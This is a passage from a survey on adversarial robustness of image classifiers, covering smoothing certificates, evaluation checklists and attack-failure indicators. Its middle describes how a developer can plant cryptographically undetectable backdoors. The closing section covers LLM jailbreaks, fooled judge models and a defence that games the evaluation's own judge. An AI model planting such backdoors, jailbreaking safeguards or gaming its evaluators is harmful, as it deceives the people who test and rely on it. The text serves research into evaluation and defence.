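Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise for each pixel value. Suppose f returns class A on a share p_A of noisy copies of x, and any other class on a share of at most p_B. The attacker now adds a change δ. The guarantee follows in four steps:

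1. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ instead of x. Inputs that lie further in the direction of δ become more likely, and inputs that lie further in the opposite direction become less likely.
2. In the worst case, f returns A on exactly the inputs that lose the most probability. These fill a half-space bounded by a flat surface at right angles to δ. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics.)
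3. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the new share for A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the same argument, the share for any other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. Class A stays ahead as long as the first share exceeds the second, which means that ‖δ‖₂ must be less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

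With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change g's label.

The guarantee is much weaker in the L∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by e gives an L2 length of e × √3,072, so the radius of 0.64 covers only L∞ changes up to about 3/255. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the same radius covers less than half a brightness step. To guarantee robustness to L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, f would have to return class A on about 99.975% of noisy copies, even though noise that strong obscures much of the picture.

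Sampling also limits the radius, because the tester has to estimate p_A. If all 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, all labeled A, the radius rises only to about 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and it takes thousands of runs of the network per image.

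The certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier depends on the L2 radius the tester chooses. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under PGD across a range of radii. At each radius, the classifier's robust accuracy lies between the two.

### Why random samples can certify but not attack

Random noise can certify g even though it almost never finds an adversarial example. The label g gives at a point depends on the average behaviour of f over a large region, which random samples can estimate and a tiny region of errors barely affects. The certificate does not apply to f, because the label f gives at a point depends on that point alone, so a tiny region of errors can contain an adversarial example that sampling never hits.

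The average can change only slowly as the attacker moves the image. In the example above, the noise has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the certified radius, so the noisy copies of the original and altered images fall in much the same region. The attacker can still find an adversarial example for f within the radius, but g will give it the same label as the original.

When two classes share all the probability, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error uses the same expression but assumes that the boundary of f is flat. Smoothing does not need that assumption, but its guarantee covers only g, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g instead of f.

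### What complexity theory rules out

Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Kaulen and colleagues note. One way to see why is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Two more neurons per variable can check that its value is exactly 0 or 1, because ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero only at those two values. A verifier that can decide whether any input makes all these checks zero can also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

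VNN-COMP includes 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. NP-completeness also doesn't prove that verification takes exponential time. Researchers could once infer that from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation doesn't make verifiers fast, because translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much larger, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to use.

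Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) raise a different limit in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. No classifier that uses at least two labels on continuous inputs can be robust everywhere. Somewhere on the line between an input labelled "cat" and one labelled "truck", the label has to change, and however small the perturbation budget, inputs close enough to that point aren't robust. They conclude that certificates for sampled inputs can't establish whether a model is robust. Their conclusion holds for robustness at every possible input, but many of the inputs near such a boundary may look like neither a cat nor a truck. Certified accuracy, like clean accuracy, is a narrower claim about images like those in the test set.

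### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The most serious theoretical limit is that a dishonest developer can hide a classifier's lack of robustness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor, a secret way to change its output by slightly altering any input. The method can turn a robust classifier into one that has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish the two.

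One version uses digital signatures. The developer holds a secret key for signing, and the classifier contains the public key for checking signatures. A 512-bit signature, for example, could fit into the lowest bits of 512 pixel values. If those bits are a valid signature for the rest of the image, the classifier gives a wrong label. Otherwise it behaves like the original classifier. The developer can sign any image by changing each value by at most one brightness step. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

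This version assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester sees only the classifier's outputs. Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check. Another version withstands testers who have the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain learning methods that give the first layer random weights and train only the last layer. The developer draws the random weights so that they contain a hidden pattern. Finding it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as a continuous form of "learning with errors", a lattice-related problem. Both versions need the underlying problems to take more than polynomial time, but not necessarily exponential time, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't by itself overturn them.

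If the assumptions hold, no efficient attack can reliably expose such a backdoor, and no efficient verifier can prove from the information the tester has that the original classifier is robust, even when it is. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored classifier, so if it could certify the robust original, it would distinguish the two, which the result rules out.

The result doesn't show that honest training produces hidden weaknesses like these, or that robustness is unprovable in general. Certified training produces networks that verifiers can handle. Smoothing also avoids the problem, because its guarantee holds for any f, including one with a backdoor. If g has a certified radius of 0.64 at an image, no smaller change to that image can alter g's label, even if the change triggers a backdoor in f. A defender may therefore be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based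 Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that pursues removal without detection.

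## How should a robustness evaluation be run and reported?

A robustness evaluation has to support the claim that no attack within the budget succeeds, but a tester can run only some of the possible attacks. A good procedure therefore tests the attacks as well as the model. The tester states the threat model, fuzzes the software, runs a standard attack suite, designs adaptive attacks, checks that the attacks work, and publishes enough for others to try attacks of their own.

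Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list most of these steps in a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in several published evaluations. They also warned against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry's team, don't satisfy all of them.

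Many researchers didn't apply the checklist. The thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke in 2020 came out after it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, blame this on a lack of tools for applying such advice systematically. Later work supplied some of those tools. AutoAttack replaced hand-tuned attacks with a fixed baseline, and Pintor's team automated the detection of failed attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, tested attacks on problems with known answers.

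### State the threat model

Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image. The statement should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For example:

An attacker has the code and the weights, and can change every value of a CIFAR-10 test image by up to 8/255. The attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label without rejecting the image.

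The attacker's goal depends on the application. The developer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones that the detector flags. The limits on the attacker should be ones that a real attacker would face. Carlini and colleagues note that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

The attacker should know how the defence works, but the defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys. The secret has to be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each image can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's outputs fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

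Anyone who later attacks the defence must also keep to its threat model. If the developers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L∞ change of 0.1 doesn't refute the claim, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 5.5. Such an example may still show that the defence has little practical use.

### Fuzz the software first

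Before attacking the classifier, the tester should look for ordinary bugs in the program around it. Otherwise a software fault may distort the robustness score, or remain in the product even if the score is good. Fuzzing suits three parts of this work.

A conventional coverage-guided fuzzer can test the code that decodes, crops and resizes image files, using crashes as the oracle. Fuzzing can also find numerical faults. TensorFuzz found inputs that made a network return "not a number". Such faults can interfere with the later attacks, because an undefined loss has an undefined gradient. An attack that has no gradient to follow may fail to change the image, which may then be counted as robust.

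The network that users run may differ from the one that researchers trained. If the deployed version stores its numbers with fewer bits, a fuzzer can search for inputs that the two versions label differently. The tester should then attack the deployed version, because an adversarial example for one version may not work on the other.

Saving an image can also undo an attack, because attacks usually compute pixel values as decimals and an ordinary image file rounds them to one of 256 brightness levels. If the attacker has to submit a file, the tester should save each adversarial image, load it again and confirm that the classifier still mislabels it.

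Faults found by fuzzing should be reported as bugs, separately from robust accuracy. Even if the fuzzer finds none, the classifier may have an adversarial example close to every test image.

### Run a standard suite

A standard suite such as AutoAttack protects against badly chosen settings. It shouldn't be the only test, and neither should the attack the developers used in training, since the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular. Running several near-copies of one attack adds little. For instance, the basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point.

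Pintor and colleagues found that when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original image. This is harmless if the tester is attacking the model directly. In a transfer attack, however, the tester then submits the original image to the target, even though an altered image that narrowly failed to fool the substitute might have fooled the target.

When there are many models to test, a fast screen can help decide which to attack first. Talluri reports that one such score, based on how well a network separates the classes internally, takes about a thirtieth of the time and ranks CIFAR-10 models much as AutoAttack does. The rank correlation is at least 0.81, so about nine in ten pairs of models come out in the same order. That is good enough for choosing candidates, but a score computed without attacking a model can't show that the model resists attack.

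### Attack the defence adaptively

Next, the tester has to find which quantity determines the defended system's output and design an attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then read the defence's source code for more ideas. They described their attempts in the order they made them, so their paper also shows how they found the weaknesses.

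It helps to start with attacks that have beaten similar defences. Carlini and colleagues say that many defences fell to existing attacks without any modification. They also recommend some controls for finding out why an attack fails:

- Remove the defence but keep every other change to the network. If the attack still fails, a part that was never meant to provide security is probably interfering with it.
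- If the defence is random, fix one set of random choices. An attack that fails even then probably has a bug. Once it succeeds, restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall.
- If the defence has an adjustable strength, set it too low to protect the model and confirm that the attack succeeds.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends leaving randomness out of defences wherever possible. It reports that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness and can make a system more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If developers keep it, they should state in the threat model how many times an attacker may submit the same image.

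Some developers test only against attackers who don't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner used such attackers in their 2017 study of detectors to show that some detectors failed even against attackers this weak. They now regret not making that purpose clear, and ask researchers not to cite the study to justify such tests.

### Check that the attacks work

Several simple checks compare results whose order is known in advance. If the results come out in the wrong order, something is wrong with the attack, however robust the model is.

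Accuracy should collapse when the budget is large enough. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn every image the same flat grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. Other norms have limits too. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of another digit is less than 9, so a reported median adversarial distance above 9 must be wrong.

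The tester should plot accuracy against the budget, increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The curve should never rise, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. The ballot classifier with masked gradients failed both checks, because its accuracy rose with the budget and was still far above zero at the largest budget.

Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop raising the attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. With changes limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they say, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, although one defence took a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. A success rate that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst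 change, because the attack may be optimising the wrong quantity.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. The tester should check this image by image. Even if the gradient attack is better on average, there should be very few images on which it fails and a black-box attack succeeds. If there are many, the gradients are probably misleading. Finding few such images is less informative, because a defence can stop both kinds of attack. Randomised models, for example, often defeat black-box attacks that use the model's output scores.

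A transfer attack is a useful addition because it doesn't use the defended model's gradients. The best substitute model is usually the same network without the defence, trained on the same data. A strong adversarially trained network is another good choice.

Gradient attacks should also beat random search. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred images and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each. The search starts with large changes and, after each success, tries only smaller ones. Random changes within a small limit cause misclassification so rarely that if they succeed on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs fixing. Random fuzzing can therefore serve as a check on the attack, with a very low standard for passing, but it can't measure the model's robustness.

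A multi-step attack should likewise do better than a single-step one, and both targeted and untargeted attacks are worth running. A model that passes all these checks may still not be robust, because each check detects only certain mistakes.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned some of these checks into measurements that a program can make during an attack. Their six indicators are:

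1. **Unavailable gradients.** The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error. The tester can replace the faulty step on the backward pass, as BPDA does, or use a loss based on the logits.
2. **Unstable predictions.** The program picks 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 from the image. If the loss there differs from the loss at the image by an average of 10% or more, the gradient is too noisy to follow, and the tester should average it over many points.
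3. **Silent success.** The attack found an adversarial example but carried on and returned a later image that the model classifies correctly. The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries had this bug. The fix is to return the best image found.
4. **Incomplete optimisation.** The best loss improved during the last ten steps by at least 1% of its range over the whole run. The attack needs more steps or a different step size.
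5. **Transfer failure.** The attack fools a simplified version of the system but not the complete one, so the tester should attack the complete one.
6. **Failure without a budget.** The attack fails even when it may change the image by any amount. It probably needs a different loss.

The program checks the first two on ten images and fixes any problem before the main attack, because attacking with useless gradients wastes time. It checks the next three after the main attack, and tries the unlimited attack on ten images if the model still looks robust.

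Pintor's team applied the indicators to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed or showed signs of failure, using 100 test images for each. The table shows the main problems they found and the robust accuracy before and after they fixed the attack.

| Defence | Problems with the original attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients; failure without a budget | 95% | 1% |
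| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions; silent success; incomplete optimisation; failure without a budget | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions; silent success; incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation; failure without a budget | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | Incomplete optimisation; failure without a budget | 77% | 1% |
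| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | Incomplete optimisation; failure without a budget | 75% | 3% |

Silent success alone affected 23% of the images for k-Winners-Take-All and 33% for the input transformations. For these images, the attack had found an adversarial example, but the software discarded it. Two control models, one undefended and one adversarially trained, triggered no indicators. Their accuracy under attack was 0% and 48%, respectively.

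Auto-PGD didn't remove the need for these checks. k-Winners-Take-All kept 35% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss, but only 9% against the repaired attack. The repaired attack still triggered two indicators, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

An indicator can show that an attack failed before anyone has found a better one, so a tester can doubt the defence's score without first breaking it. Repairing the attack is harder. Adding steps is easy, but attacking a complete defence or choosing a new loss still requires someone who understands the system.

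A warning doesn't always mean that the score is badly wrong. On five models from RobustBench, Auto-PGD without a budget failed on between two and five of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the attack had certainly got stuck. But it may have got stuck far outside the 8/255 budget, and other attacks have lowered AutoAttack's scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks very little. For such a network, failure of the unlimited attack is a reason to try another loss, but weak evidence of a large error. The result for a sixth model, from outside RobustBench, is more suspicious because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images and the model kept 90% accuracy within the budget.

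### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on a defended model, the tester doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann and colleagues remove this uncertainty by altering the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists:

1. Take a test image x and keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Generate random images well inside the permitted region around x, and others on its edge, at exactly the distance ε.
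3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it separates the inner images from the edge images without a single mistake. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x. The classifier puts x in the inner class, so each edge image is an adversarial example within the budget.
5. Repeat this for many test images and record how often the attack succeeds.

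The new classifier keeps most of the defence, including anything that might interfere with the gradients. The researchers scale its outputs to the range of the original logits so that problems caused by very large logits remain. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

The test must not be too easy. To check this, the tester tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If the random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. The tester can make the test harder by training on more inner images or by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge images. Zimmermann's team recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search.

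Three attacks on one defence left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. The test therefore distinguished the good attack from the two mediocre ones without using those accuracies.

Defences with detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task. In the second, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

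Zimmermann's team applied the test to thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations, and it exposed the flaws in eleven. Nobody had previously broken two of these defences. For one, by Sarkar and others, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The researchers then discovered that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they froze these statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

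The other was a detector by Yang and others. The original attack, which did not account for the detector, scored 26% on the first version of the test and 63% on the second. A new attack that imitated the internal features of a normal image scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The planted problem can't reveal this error because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search also succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

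All thirteen evaluations were flawed, so the study doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had drastically lowered the defences' accuracy. These attacks may have been too weak to find every adversarial example, or the planted examples may have been harder to find than real ones. Either way, when an attack scores low on the test, its failure to find an adversarial example isn't reliable evidence of robustness, but the examples it does find are still valid.

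### What an attack's path reveals

PGD produces an image at each step, and most evaluations use only the last one. The intermediate images can show that the attack was still improving when it stopped, or that it produced an adversarial example and then moved away from it. The path is not a reliable measure of the model's robustness.

Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. He trained a network with two convolutional layers three ways: normally, with adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and with adversarial training at 0.2. He then recorded 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The table shows each model's accuracy under a separate attack with three restarts.

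| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose along nearly the same curve for the two adversarially trained models, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule recorded these curves at a budget of 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar. They don't support his conclusion that the loss curve can't distinguish models whose robustness differs by almost 60 points, because that gap is at a budget of 0.2.

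His result for the direction of the gradient is more convincing. He measured how closely successive gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average at the first step was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Despite this large difference, the models had very similar robust accuracy at the same budget, so agreement between gradients is a poor sign of whether a model is robust.

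Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed distinguished the models best. This is partly circular, because robust accuracy counts the images that survive all 20 steps. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% of the correctly classified images should survive for one adversarially trained model and 89% for the other, so the difference between them at this budget can't be very large. The study covers one small network and one dataset, so it is mainly a warning against replacing robust accuracy with a description of the attack's path.

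### Report results so that others can try

A tester who runs several attacks should combine their results image by image, as AutoAttack does, and count an image as robust only if no attack succeeds on it. This avoids conclusions such as "model 1 is better against one attack and model 2 against another", which are useless if one attack is much weaker than the other.

The report should also give accuracy on clean images, since a defence that greatly lowers it may not be worth using. If the system can reject images, the report should say how many clean ones it rejects. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, but useless if it catches attacks by rejecting many clean images too. A plot of the detection rate against the rate of false alarms on clean images shows this trade-off at every threshold.

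The report should give each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks with default settings. Comparisons with earlier defences should use their lowest known scores, so if a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%. If a verifier can handle the network, the report should also give the certified accuracy beside the attack's result, as a lower bound on robust accuracy.

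Sampling error also limits how precise a result can be. If a model has a robust accuracy of p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's measured robust accuracy is 50% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. The interval extends about 10 points either way with 100 images and about 1 point with 10,000. A one-point lead on 1,000 images is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

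Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 images withstand the attack only on model 1 and 10 only on model 2. Model 1 leads by 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is about 0.6 points. With separate sets of images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, too large to tell which model is more robust. Neither standard error accounts for a weak attack, which can make the score far too high however many images the tester uses.

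Finally, the developers should publish their code and the exact trained model they tested, ideally with a single command that classifies one image using the complete defence. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them. Published code also lets readers find mistakes that can't be seen in the paper, such as the one-line error in Sabre's evaluation. Outside checks are useful even after a careful evaluation, but Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

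### What official standards ask for

Official documents cover parts of this procedure. According to Wang and colleagues, international standards define robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish that, so a tester needs a threat model to turn the definition into a claim that an experiment can refute.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides terms for writing a threat model and classifies attacks and mitigations. The OECD's catalogue entry on the NIST report, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), lists attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge among the topics the report covers. The 2019 checklist requires the same three parts in a threat model. The entry describes the report's aim as a common language for future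 standards and practice guides.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report from 2021, describes methods and processes for measuring the robustness of neural networks. According to Wang and colleagues, its definition of robustness mainly concerns changes in the input data, such as a move to a different domain. This is closer to corruption robustness than to resistance to a deliberate attack. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, does distinguish between the two.

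Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness. These methods suit small networks and networks trained to be verifiable. For an ordinary adversarially trained image classifier, current verifiers may prove almost nothing, so a tester who follows Part 2 will still need strong attacks to find out how robust the network is.

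### When the problem has no clear definition

This procedure needs a correct label and an exact budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research has moved to problems that have neither and are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a large language model produce harmful text despite its safeguards.

It is easy to check whether a classifier has labelled a cat as a truck, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another language model. Such judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack may fool the judge too. An earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* describes an extreme case in which a defence runs the evaluation's own judge internally and blocks every answer the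 judge labels harmful. The defence would therefore get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

Jailbreaks usually have no budget either, because any prompt that works counts. The tester can't plot success against the size of the change or check that the attack succeeds at the largest size. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. The search is also harder, because text consists of separate symbols and gradients are a poorer guide to which ones to change. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found better jailbreaks than automated attacks did. That result may be out of date, but if it still holds, the failure of an automated attack is weak evidence of safety. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

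Rando and colleagues want to measure scientific progress on narrow problems with precise rules, which would serve the same purpose as norm limits for images. One candidate would be jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. An objection is that real attackers have no such limits, so this research avoids the problem that matters. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a serious weakness in a real system is also valuable, even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly.

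It is hard to specify which outputs a language model should avoid, because an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless. This weakens another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images because a language model only has to always avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to label every image correctly.

The history of image defences supports the call for narrower problems. Researchers had exact labels, exact budgets and usable gradients, yet most published evaluations overstated robustness. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer language models are generally harder to attack. They attribute this to progress against average-case failures and say worst-case security has barely improved.
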